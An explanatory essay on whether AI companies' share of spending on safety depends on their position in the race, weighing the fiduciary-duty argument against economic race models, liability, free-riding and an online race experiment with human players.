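# AI companies' safety spending, their position in the race, and the fiduciary-duty argument

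## The claim and the argument behind it

Companies that develop advanced AI divide their staff, money and computing power between making their systems more powerful (capability spending) and making them safe (safety spending). A company's race position is its rank among competitors by model capability, together with how far ahead or behind it is.

There is reason to expect a company's position in the race to affect the division. A company six months ahead of its nearest rival can hold a model back for two months of extra tests and still release first, whereas a company level with its rival would lose its place. Race models, in which competitors choose between speed and safety, build on this trade-off. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) note in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that in a race with no finishing line, the further ahead a front-runner is, the less incentive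 it has to trade safety for speed.

The contrary claim is that AI companies keep putting their resources into capability whether they are ahead or behind in the race. Its proponents often give a legal explanation, arguing that directors owe a duty to shareholders and that shareholders gain more from speed than from safety.

### Three ways for spending to track position

The claim is hard to test as it stands, because "tracking position" can mean at least three things. Tracking by rank means that, on a given date, the leading company spends a larger share of its resources on safety than the companies behind it. Tracking by size of lead means that this share grows with the distance to the next competitor, so a leader that is a year ahead spends a larger share than a leader that is a month ahead. Tracking over time means that a company changes its safety spending as its position changes, for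 instance by cutting tests when a rival catches up.

A company's lead can easily change while its rank stays the same. Suppose a company stays first for two years while its lead shrinks from twelve months to one, and that it halves the share of computing power it gives to safety. Its rank alone would not explain the cut, but a race model would predict it from the shrinking lead.

Comparisons by rank are also weak because only a handful of companies are near the front, and they differ in much besides position. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, found that of three leading companies, Anthropic had written most of the papers on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), and suggested the company's values and history as one possible reason. If a company like that happens to lead, safety spending will correlate with rank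 even though rank didn't cause it. Following one company over time avoids this problem but introduces another, because revenue, regulation and the dangers of the models also change during that time.

The comparison also depends on whether safety spending is measured in dollars or as a share of a company's resources. A leader with ten times a follower's revenue can spend more dollars on safety while giving it a smaller share. The claim about where companies put their resources is most naturally read as being about shares, though the amount of safety work may matter more for the public.

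### What safety spending buys, and which parts sell

Safety spending covers alignment research, testing before release, safeguards and security, and companies have different reasons to pay for each. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 by kind of work, and asked whether each kind would help a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or make the product more useful.

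Alignment research aims to make a model do what its developers intend. The largest group of papers, 39%, dealt with human feedback, a method in which people rate a model's answers and the company trains the model to give answers like the ones they prefer. It began as a safety technique but also made chatbots much more helpful, so a company indifferent to safety would still pay for it. Papers on power-seeking, the worry that an AI system might gather money or influence because they help with almost any goal, made up 4%. Delaney and colleagues saw little commercial incentive for this work, since some ways of preventing power-seeking would also make a system worse at pursuing its users' goals. Their counts are more than two years old, and published papers are a poor measure of budgets, but this commercial difference between the two kinds of work still holds.

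Before releasing a model, companies test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and for ways around its restrictions. This testing takes time, but it also has some commercial value, because good results reassure customers and regulators and drawing out a model's abilities can teach engineers how to improve it. These commercial motives give a company a reason to design tests that its models will pass.

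Safeguards are the protections on a model in use, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring how people use it, and closing the accounts of those who misuse it. Customers will pay for some of this. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one provider that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use the AI model as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency's reputation suffers, so agencies will pay more for a safer model. The provider therefore earns something from safety even when accidents cost it nothing directly. It may still invest too little, because bargaining over fees leaves part of the gain with the agencies. Tsoy considers everyday errors, not catastrophic risks. Customers' willingness to pay is a much weaker guide to the value of preventing a catastrophe,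 because most of the victims would never have bought the product.

Security protects models and internal systems from theft and tampering. A stolen model is a loss to its owner, so a company would buy a good deal of security out of self-interest alone, though perhaps not enough to stop a hostile state. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's account of its own governance, cites that level of security as an example of something leaders might neglect if they put being first to market above everything else.

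A company can thus report rising safety spending while most of the increase goes to work that it would have paid for anyway.

### Directors, shareholders and outsiders

Shareholders elect a company's board of directors, and the board appoints and oversees the chief executive. Directors have fiduciary duties, meaning they must by law act with care and loyalty for the company and the people it is run for. Lawyers have long disagreed about who those people are. Under the doctrine of shareholder primacy, directors must run the company for the benefit of its shareholders. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places the company statutes of common-law countries on a scale that starts from this doctrine, with those of the United Kingdom, Canada, New Zealand and India giving directors more room to consider employees and others.

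Two further legal ideas complicate the fiduciary-duty argument. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess informed, good-faith decisions by directors who have no conflict of interest. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Anthropic is one, and OpenAI's operating company has been one since October 2025 (Latsonas 2026, *The Punctilio of Humanity*).

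The most important economic idea here is the externality, a harm that falls on people outside the company and so does not appear in its accounts. Pollution is the standard example. Askell and colleagues expected AI to produce many such harms, some too diffuse for a court to trace to one company. They also pointed out that a company cannot pay out more than it has. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company, a worse one costs its shareholders nothing extra, so the company has reason to give the worst outcomes too little weight.

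### The fiduciary argument

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gave a short version of the argument in May 2023, just after he left Google. *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked* (Royle, 2023) quotes him as saying that Google had acted about as responsibly as one could expect under capitalism, and that the company is "legally obliged to maximize utility for its shareholders".

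Anthropic makes a more careful case. Only shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors, and directors often receive part of their pay in shares. Anthropic leaves open whether the law allows directors to favour anyone else, and holds that the mechanisms of accountability "push directors to prioritize the financial interests of stockholders" all the same. (It was introducing a structure meant to counteract that push, so it had some reason to describe the default starkly.)

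Set out in full, and as strongly as possible, the argument runs:

1. Directors must run the company for the benefit of its shareholders.
2. Beyond some point, safety spending costs the company speed or revenue.
3. In a race to build advanced AI, speed largely decides shareholders' returns.
4. Directors therefore may not fund safety beyond the point where it pays for itself.
5. This limit binds leaders and followers alike, so safety spending does not follow race position.

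People have disputed every premise. Anthropic denies that safety and revenue usually conflict, and describes public benefit and commercial success as "often strongly synergistic" in day-to-day decisions. Askell and colleagues concede that late entrants to a market often do better than pioneers, which would weaken the link between speed and returns. Whether courts hold directors to shareholder primacy is a question of case law.

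The last step is the weakest, though, because a rule that applies equally to everyone does not make everyone spend equally. Directors who care only about profit will buy another unit of safety as long as the profit it brings in, *v*, exceeds the profit lost through delay, *c*. A lead lowers *c*, because a month's delay no longer means losing the market to a rival. More safety spending then becomes profitable, so a board devoted entirely to its shareholders should spend more. So far, the duty to shareholders implies that a company's safety spending will depend on its position in the race.

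The conclusion can still be defended by appealing to externalities. If a safety measure protects only outsiders, *v* is close to zero, so lowering *c* changes nothing as long as delay has any cost. The leader will use its spare time to extend its lead or increase profits. This version of the argument is more plausible but narrower. Safety work that improves the product or protects the company could vary with the company's position in the race, while work that protects everyone else would stay minimal at every position. Total safety spending cannot be used to test this because it combines the two kinds of work. For measures against the largest disasters, *v* is also never quite zero, because those disasters would hurt the company and its customers too.

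### The same pattern without the law

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI then, set out the competitive half of the argument in 2019 without relying on fiduciary duty. They argue that customers, liability law and regulators together make safety worth paying for in most industries, but that all three are weaker in AI. Customers, and often developers, cannot judge how safe a complex model is. Many of the harms fall on third parties, and regulators struggle to keep up.

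Competition then makes matters worse, because when one company cuts its safety work to move faster, it improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's. The others cut theirs to recover, and all of them end up roughly where they started, but with more dangerous products. Askell and colleagues took this "race to the bottom" from an earlier race model by Armstrong and others. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a newer model in which each firm gives safety a smaller share as more firms enter. Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot from being early, do not race to the bottom in the same way. Their best answer is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make drug companies bear much more of the cost of unsafe products.

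They analyse companies as if only profit mattered, but they call this a worst case and say they do not believe it. They also warn that treating companies as profit-driven can help make them so. According to the fiduciary argument, the law requires this worst case: people inside a company may care about the public, but the directors may not spend shareholders' money on it. The two accounts imply different remedies. If competition holds well-meaning companies back, an agreement among them to slow down would free them to spend more on safety. If the duty to shareholders holds them back, they would also need a change in the law or in their charters.

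Other causes could produce the same pattern. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, discusses the work of the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who argue that boards drop social commitments partly because they fear a takeover and partly because they *believe* they must maximise shareholder value. That belief would have the same effect as a real duty even if it were mistaken. The chapter also describes pressure from employees who hold shares and from large suppliers such as Microsoft. Both helped return Sam Altman to OpenAI in 2023 after a nonprofit board with no duty to maximise profit had dismissed him. Pressure can also come from investors. A 2025 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, about climate change, observes that a board may be free to consider outside harms while fund managers insist on returns because of their own financial duties.

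The law could also be as strict as Hinton believes without producing the pattern, because profit-seeking directors with a long lead may find it profitable to spend more on safety. Evidence that companies do not turn leads into safety is therefore a poor guide to what the law requires, and a court ruling that gives directors wide discretion is weak evidence of how they spend. Comparing companies with different legal forms would be more informative. If public benefit corporations and ordinary corporations divide their resources in much the same way at similar positions in the race, fiduciary duty is probably not the main cause.

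### The evidence on competition

There is little direct evidence even for the half about competition. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of research for governments, relied on economic theory and studies of other industries. In those industries, companies in highly competitive markets tend to under-invest in safety if fixed costs are high, each extra user costs little and network effects are strong. The report acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in AI were lacking, and that the risk of losing users' trust might lead companies to invest more in safety.

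Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) remain cautious in the second edition. They write that companies that invest heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages", and that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less careful one. Several leading developers have nonetheless adopted common safety measures voluntarily, and in 2025 twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models. This is more than one would expect in a simple race to the bottom, although a published plan does not commit a company to spending a particular sum, and Bengio and colleagues find little evidence on whether the voluntary measures work in the long run. Their discussion of market failures covers externalities, competition and unclear liability, but not directors' duties. They contrast cautious companies with faster ones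 but do not consider whether the cautious ones are ahead or behind.

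## What economic models predict for leaders and followers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each free to trade precautions for speed. This model is behind the phrase "race to the bottom", but it also gives the clearest reason why a lead should make a company safer.

Every team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is how much it minds losing. The value of *e* ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where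 a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the second team trails the leader by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can stay behind and get (1 − *e*)*s*. It can also overtake, but to make up for its lower capability it must cut its own safety to just under *s* − *d*. Having won, it gets just under *s* − *d*. Overtaking therefore pays only if

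*s* − *d* > (1 − *e*)*s*,

which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. The leader can keep its safety at *d*/*e* without tempting the follower to undercut it, and it has no reason to go lower, because its own payoff is *s*. Once *d* is as large as *e*, it can afford complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues arrive at the same formula.

If *e* = 0.5, a rival's safe win is half as bad as a disaster. A leader that is ahead by 0.1 can then hold safety at 0.2 at most, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If it set safety at 0.3, the follower's expected payoff would be 0.15 from staying behind and almost 0.2 from overtaking, so it would overtake. With a lead of 0.4, the leader can hold safety at 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%.

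Strictly speaking, *d*/*e* is an upper limit on the leader's precautions. A follower more reckless than it needs to be could force the leader lower, but never below *d*, because at that level even a follower with no precautions would only draw level. Both limits rise with the size of the lead. A team that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions, so the model predicts that safety depends on the size of the lead rather than on rank alone.

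### What a duty to shareholders would change

A duty to shareholders would enter this model through *e*. A company's shareholders gain less from a rival's safe AI than from the company's own, though the public may gain equally from both. Directors who count only their shareholders' gains would therefore set *e* close to 1. At *e* = 1, a lead of 0.1 supports safety of 0.1 and a lead of 0.4 supports 0.4. Both safety levels are half what they were, but the longer lead still supports four times as much safety. A strict duty would make the leader more reckless, but its safety would still depend on its position.

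*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models a way to lower *e*, in which companies promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits from AI. Losing is then less bad for a company, because some of the winner's prize goes to causes the loser also values. If companies pledge half the prize and value a donated dollar at 80 cents, *e* falls from 0.5 to about 0.28 under the paper's formula. A leader ahead by 0.1 can then keep safety at 0.36 instead of 0.2.

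Position can only matter if the teams know it. When nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, Armstrong and colleagues find that every team chooses the same safety. When each knows only its own capability, more capable teams choose more safety. The risk is lowest when everyone is ignorant. With two teams, *e* = 0.5 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, their formulas give an average disaster risk of 50% if nobody knows anything and 67% if everyone knows everything. (It is 78% if each team knows only its own capability.)

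The model relies heavily on the assumption that winning is all or nothing, under which a leader's only use for spare capability is to improve safety. A real company that is a year ahead could also use the year to build a better product and charge more for it.

### When a lead can also earn money

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms decide at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. A firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises steadily, but more slowly than the capability of a firm developing at full speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk tends to grow as the gap widens.

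In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the follower always races. The leader races to a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. If the two firms are level and not far above the threshold, both wait for the threshold to catch up and then advance at the speed of safety progress. But if safety has fallen too far behind, the leader races permanently, because waiting would cost it too much profit and leave it exposed for too long.

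Whether firms will pace depends on how the danger compares with the profit growth they give up by pacing. Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's profit rises with its own capability, *β* the rate at which it falls with the rival's, and *g* the speed of safety progress, with full speed equal to 1. If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If one firm races instead of pacing while its rival's path stays the same, its profit grows faster by (1 − *g*)*α*. When the danger is below the first quantity, it is too small to sustain pacing. When it is above the second, pacing is an equilibrium (neither firm gains by changing its strategy alone) and all-out racing is not. Between the two, both are equilibria.

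With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh consider a danger of 0.9, with the leader at the safety threshold and its rival slightly behind. If the rival will race regardless, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of current profit by slowing down until the rival catches up and 0.3448 by racing, so it races for a gain of about 1.5%. If it expected the rival to catch up and then pace as well, it would slow down. Whether the leader slows down therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do as well as on the size of its lead.

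The firms in this model care only about profit, so even a board that served only its shareholders could decide to slow down. More patient firms are at least as likely to slow down as less patient ones, which suggests that impatient investors could push a firm not to. The model does not explain safety budgets, because it assumes that safety advances by itself and that firms choose only their speed. Applied to spending, it predicts that a leader will sometimes cut back on capability and that a follower never will.

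The model also reaches a different conclusion about information than Armstrong and colleagues do. In their model, each team chooses once, so knowing about rivals only adds to the temptation to skimp on safety. Here, firms can respond to each other, and a threat to resume racing deters cheating only if rivals can see it. A firm can hide a speed-up for a time by keeping its strongest models internal. If safety advances at half of full speed and the delay before rivals notice is six months, a cheating firm gains a hidden lead worth three months of full-speed work. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing can then survive only if the delay is short enough.

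*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a much simpler game with the same three zones, and also had people play it. Two developers each work either safely or unsafely. Against a rival that is always safe, a developer earns 59 by staying safe and, if no disaster follows, 121.6 by being unsafe. If both must commit to one approach throughout, mutual safety is stable only when unsafe work carries at least a 51.5% risk of disaster. Both working unsafely remains stable up to a risk of 92.1%, because a developer that stays safe against an unsafe rival earns just 5.4.

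### The number of companies and the size of the prize

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) treats two competitors as a special case and studies how firms divide their resources between speed and safety as the number of firms changes. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of mental work.) In this model, each new entrant reduces the share of resources that every firm puts into safety. Firms expect to gain from reaching AGI when the market is below a critical size, but above that size they expect to lose and race anyway.

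Racing for a prize with negative value can be rational. Suppose a safe win is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the loser, a catastrophe is worth −2 to every firm, and whoever builds AGI has a 40% chance of causing one. Winning is then worth 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, which is worse than a world without AGI, but losing is worth −0.8. A firm that is sure its rival will go ahead therefore prefers to win. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that firms hit by a catastrophe either way "may as well participate". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses investment theory to derive a similar range of conditions, which it calls the "suicide region".

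The critical size also determines how an increase in companies' resources affects safety. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, they can also make it safer when there are few firms, because firms spend some of the extra money on safety, but they make it more dangerous when there are many. This result depends on the number of competitors, not on who is leading, though a lead long enough to make rivals give up would presumably have a similar effect to reducing that number.

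Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure the separate reasons for hurrying. Three identical labs each choose what share of their computing power goes to capability research. They do so over a period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses the best human scientists. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. Slower work gives safety knowledge more time to build up, so another month of delay usually lowers the total danger. Gan asks how large that reduction must be before a lab will accept the month. The answer is

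*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* the monthly discount rate, *κ* how sharply the odds of winning depend on arriving early, and *π* the prize's share of the industry's total value.

With three labs, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 7.5% and *π* = 0.5, this comes to about 8.3% a month. Ordinary impatience accounts for 0.25 points, the externality for 0.5, because each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates, and the contest for the prize for the remaining 7.5. If a single rule bound all three labs, 0.25% would be enough to justify the month, since no lab could gain on another. Racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while labs under the common rule take 69 months with a 6% chance.

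The common rule in this comparison maximises the labs' joint profits and excludes all losses outside the industry. An investor with equal holdings in all three labs would want the slow path. The race hurts shareholders as a group, even though each company's directors may serve their own shareholders by racing.

The exact figures deserve little weight. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose *κ* so that the labs would put half their computing power into research. As the paper acknowledges, that choice largely fixes how big the contest part turns out to be. When full-speed development has a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the contest explains 44% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, down from 65%. (Both figures average over the order in which one removes the two causes.)

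The case of identical labs doesn't cover leaders, but the contest formula can be applied to unequal labs. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against each rival by 2.5, so a lab a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time instead of a third. Gaining one more month on its rivals adds *κp*(1 − *p*) to a lab's chance of winning, where *p* is its present chance. Weighing that gain against what the lab already stands to lose in a catastrophe, with Gan's other numbers unchanged, gives a contest part of the hurdle of about 6.3% for a lab a year ahead, compared with 7.5% for level labs. The contest part falls below 2% only with a three-year head start.

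This calculation goes beyond the paper. A lead weakens the pressure to race, as the simpler model predicts, but a lead of a few months hardly weakens it. If real leads are that short, companies could behave exactly as race models assume and still show no visible link between position and safety.

### How rivals respond to restraint

Whether a leader gains by slowing down also depends on how its competitors respond, and the models differ on this. UChicago Harris reports that, in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that can convincingly commit to a slower and safer path should lead its competitors to slow down too, which may leave all of them better off. In Gan's race model, when one lab nearly stops its research, its rivals cut theirs from 50% of computing power to 35%. Risk falls from 75% to 57%, roughly a quarter of the reduction that the same restraint would achieve if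 every lab were bound by it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower does not slow down until it has caught up.

Labs can also devote a larger share of their computing power to safety while the race speeds up. When Gan raises every lab's fixed safety share from 5% to 25%, the labs increase capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving nothing for customers. The model doesn't count revenue from customers, so this response is more extreme than a real company's would be. Risk falls to about 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also held research down.

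### Customers as a source of safety

In the models so far, safety competes with speed for the same resources. In Tsoy's model, businesses pay more for a safer chatbot, so safety spending can pay for itself, and competition among those businesses increases safety. A business whose chatbot makes fewer costly mistakes can charge less and take customers from the others. Because part of its gain is their loss, each business generally invests more in safety than would be best for the industry as a whole. With three businesses selling fairly similar products (halfway between unrelated and identical), Tsoy's formulas imply that a cut in one business's costs is worth two-thirds more to that business than to the industry.

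The company that supplies the AI model has its own reason to invest in safety. One round of safety training benefits every business it serves, so the more clients it has, the more it earns from that training. A supplier with many customers should therefore spend more dollars on everyday safety, whether or not its model is the most capable. In Tsoy's extension, adding competing suppliers lowers the fees but does not change the level of safety investment, provided clients find it costly to switch. If position in the race and safety spending turned out to be correlated, sales could be the cause of both.

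This model leaves out rare catastrophes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that fierce competition will lead to considerable investment in safety against many kinds of accident, but argues that AI companies neglect research on catastrophic ones.

An AI company uses its chips for capability research, safety research and serving customers, so it can take extra computing power for safety from either of the other two uses. Gan (2026) compares these two options in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, starting with a lab that gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers.

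If safety's share rises to about 15% and the increase comes entirely out of service to customers, every new capability still arrives on its original date. Customers lose 11.5% of the service they would otherwise have had over the 18 months. If the lab does most of this extra safety work early, when what it learns can protect against more of the later danger, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a milder scenario.

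This bears on the second premise of the fiduciary argument, that beyond some point safety spending reduces a company's speed or revenue. The premise still holds, since worse service presumably means less revenue. But the third premise is that *speed* determines shareholders' returns, and safety research that takes resources only from serving customers doesn't slow the company. A company could triple its safety research and keep its place in the race if its owners accepted lower sales for a year or two.

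Taking the computing power from research delays that research less than one might expect. Near the 15% allocation, Gan estimates a delay of 0.11 months, a little over three days, per percentage point. Halving a lab's research share from the starting point delays the finish by only 4.1 months, because the stock of chips keeps growing and the lab does its later work with more of them. Which source is cheaper depends mainly on how much of the research computing power could serve customers once the research was finished. Based on one lab's 2026 accounts, research would be the cheaper source.

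In this model, a regulator trying to reduce risk chooses the policy, so the results show what a lab *could* do rather than what a profit-seeking lab would do. The regulator may delay any milestone by up to 12 months, a limit that represents the lab's lead over a rival. No policy in the baseline comparisons uses more than 5.5 of those months. Customers' losses limit safety in these comparisons, so, surprisingly, a longer lead would not have increased it.

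### Free-riding on rivals' safety research

A lab that delays a release to test it bears the whole cost of the delay and makes its own model safer. But once a lab publishes a method from its safety research, its rivals can use it for free.

Suppose a new method would cost $10 billion to develop and would lower the chance of a shared catastrophe, a benefit worth $6 billion to each of three companies. The total benefit would be $18 billion, so the work is worth doing. But a company that paid for it alone would lose $4 billion, while one that waited for another to pay would gain $6 billion. If all three wait, nobody does the work, even though each board has judged its own shareholders' interests correctly.

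A mild version of this appears in Tsoy's model. When the supplier does more safety training, the businesses using its model cut their own by the same effective amount. Total safety does not fall, but it rises only once the businesses have no safety training left to cut.

Free-riding gives leaders and followers different incentives. A follower can often wait and copy the leader's methods, but the leader has nobody to copy. The leader may also have more to lose. If the method above were worth $12 billion to the largest company and $3 billion to each of the others, the largest would pay for all of it and the others for none. Safety spending would then depend on a company's rank, even if the lead were tiny. However, publishing findings saves rivals from doing the work themselves and so shortens the lead, which gives the leader a reason to spend less. A leader could respond by keeping its findings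 secret or by choosing research that helps only its own models.

By the same logic, sharing capability research would slow it. In Gan's race model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan notes that in practice labs publish with a delay and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals also see what they publish, and each of these weakens the effect.

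### Limited liability

Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and its next model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. A $30 billion safety measure would halve that chance. In expectation, this would save society $50 billion (half a percent of $10 trillion), which is $20 billion more than the measure costs. But the owners can lose no more than the company itself, so the measure would save them only $5 billion (half a percent of $1 trillion). A board that counts only the owners' money would therefore reject it. Making the company liable for all the damage would not change the decision, because the company cannot pay out more than it is worth.

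A company's position in the race affects how much a safety measure costs it. Suppose that $27 billion of the $30 billion cost is profit the company would lose to a close rival by delaying the release, and the other $3 billion pays for engineers and computing power. If the company's lead is so large that the delay costs nothing, the measure costs $3 billion and saves the owners $5 billion, so the same board approves it. If the direct cost were $6 billion, the board would reject the measure however large the company's lead, even though the benefit to society would still far exceed the cost.

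The company's size matters too. At a value of $2 trillion the owners would save $10 billion, and the $6 billion measure would pass.

Liability may still deter a company from some of this risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that a company cannot know in advance whether a misaligned system would cause a survivable loss or an existential catastrophe. Because both would come from the same failure, the threat of paying for a survivable loss discourages both. This works only if liability is large enough to matter and courts can trace the harm. In Tsoy's model of ordinary accidents, shifting liability from the businesses to the supplier changes only the fees. New liability increases safety investment if training can prevent most of the accidents it covers. Otherwise, it can reduce safety investment because it leaves everyone with less profit to invest.

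### When position would stop mattering

Several of these models can produce safety spending that does not depend on race position, for different reasons. One is that companies might not know where they stand. In Armstrong's model, teams that don't know their positions all choose the same level of safety. Such ignorance is hard to believe when companies publish test results with every release, but it is more plausible for the AI systems they keep internal.

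If profits keep growing with capability while the danger to the companies themselves stays small, Fudenberg and Koh's firms have no reason to pace themselves, and a leader with time to spare uses it to get further ahead. Leads might also be too short to change the odds of winning much, as in the calculation from Gan's contest. Something other than the lead might limit what a lab does. With four or five labs in Gan's race model, each already puts all the computing power left over from safety into research, so a small change in a lab's position may have no effect. Spending on the everyday safety that customers pay for could also rise and fall with sales, regardless of the company's lead.

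Short leads and growing profits are both realistic for AI, so a flat pattern would not be strange. These models all predict too little safety without including a legal duty, directors or courts. Except for the regulator in Gan's funding model, the decision-makers pursue a payoff, and safety falls short because they bear only part of the harm or want the prize for being first. Armstrong and colleagues write of "teams", which need not be companies. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, whose governments have no shareholders.

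A fiduciary duty could still explain why managers who fear a disaster act as if only profit mattered, but so could pressure from investors or a founder who badly wants to win.

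## Experiments and role-play exercises on AI races

Race models predict that a leader will take more care the further ahead it is, but they assume that people respond to incentives in a particular way. To test this assumption, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had pairs of strangers play the game from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* online for money. Each player acted for a company pursuing "technological supremacy".

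### The rules of the online race

In each round, both players simultaneously choose safe or unsafe development. A safe move takes a player one step forward, and an unsafe move takes them one and a half. Unsafe moves also earn more immediately, with 2.4 units instead of 1 against a safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20% chance of being the last, so players can't plan for the final move. The player ahead at the end wins 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

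Only a winner, or both players in a tie, can suffer a setback, which wipes out everything the player earned in the race. The probability of a setback is the share of the player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner who played unsafe in six of nine rounds under the 60% maximum would have a 40% chance of losing everything.

These payoffs usually give a leader more reason for caution than a follower has. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, each unsafe move by a player who is certain to win adds 6.7 percentage points to the chance of losing about 110 units. The expected loss is roughly 7 units, for an extra 1.4 in earnings. A player who is certain to lose gains the same 1.4 and risks nothing. When the maximum risk is 10%, the leader's expected loss is only about 1.2 units, less than the 1.4 gained, so even a player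 with a secure lead has no reason to be careful.

### What the players responded to

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their hypotheses so that they could not change them to fit the results. They expected players to choose safe development more often under the 90% maximum than under the 60% maximum. They also expected a player's appetite for risk, which they measured with a choice among six coin-flip gambles, to predict unsafe moves.

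The results supported neither prediction. Players chose unsafe development in 56% of their moves under both maximums, and their choice of gamble barely predicted how they raced. Fernández Domingos and Han then added the group with a 10% maximum, which chose unsafe development in 64% of its moves. Players were more cautious when the danger was greater, but a ninefold difference in the maximum risk changed the share of unsafe moves by less than eight percentage points.

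The researchers then looked for other factors that might explain the choices, using 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. These analyses were exploratory. The researchers chose them after seeing their predictions fail, which makes it more likely that some of the patterns are flukes.

Players who had just played safe were more likely to switch to an unsafe move if their rival had just played unsafe. Their odds of doing so were 84% higher (p = 0.002), which would raise a 50% chance to 65%.

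Position had a weaker effect. When both players had just chosen safe, being one full step ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe move by 26%, which would turn an even chance into 43%. One round can change the gap by only half a step. The effect is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048, where the usual threshold is 0.05) when the analysis adjusts for each player's first move, and it is not significant without that adjustment (p = 0.113).

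It also depends on what the player has just done. For players whose last move was unsafe, the combined estimates give the opposite result, and a one-step lead goes with about a fifth higher odds of another unsafe move. In simpler versions of the analysis, which assume that position has the same effect in every situation, being ahead also goes with slightly more unsafe play, though not significantly. The finding that gave the paper its title therefore has thin support.

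The effect of the rival's last move is also somewhat uncertain. The preregistered version of the analysis allows each pair its own baseline level of unsafe play. In that version, the two effects are almost equal in size and both narrowly miss significance (p = 0.057 for the rival's move and 0.064 for position). But when Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the human data with a different method in *Humans Are More Diverse*, the rival's last move carried 48% of the predictive weight and the gap between the players 14%. Their model predicted individual choices only a little better than chance, so most of what people did remains unexplained.

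### What this means for the claim about position

These results give some support to the view that position doesn't matter, since the effect of a lead is small and fragile in a game whose payoffs mostly favour careful leaders. But the players sped up when their competitors did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies focus on capability whatever their competitors do.

A player that responds to a rival's move is also partly responding to its own position in the race. If a leader is one step ahead and its rival starts to play unsafe, the lead shrinks by half a step each round until the leader also plays unsafe. A leader that copies the rival at once is protecting its lead before losing it. For a real company, this would be tracking over time.

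Copying makes it hard to see whether a company's safety level tracks its position in the race, though. If two companies match each other's moves, their safety levels rise and fall together, so comparing leader and follower on any given date will show little difference, even if both are reacting strongly to the race.

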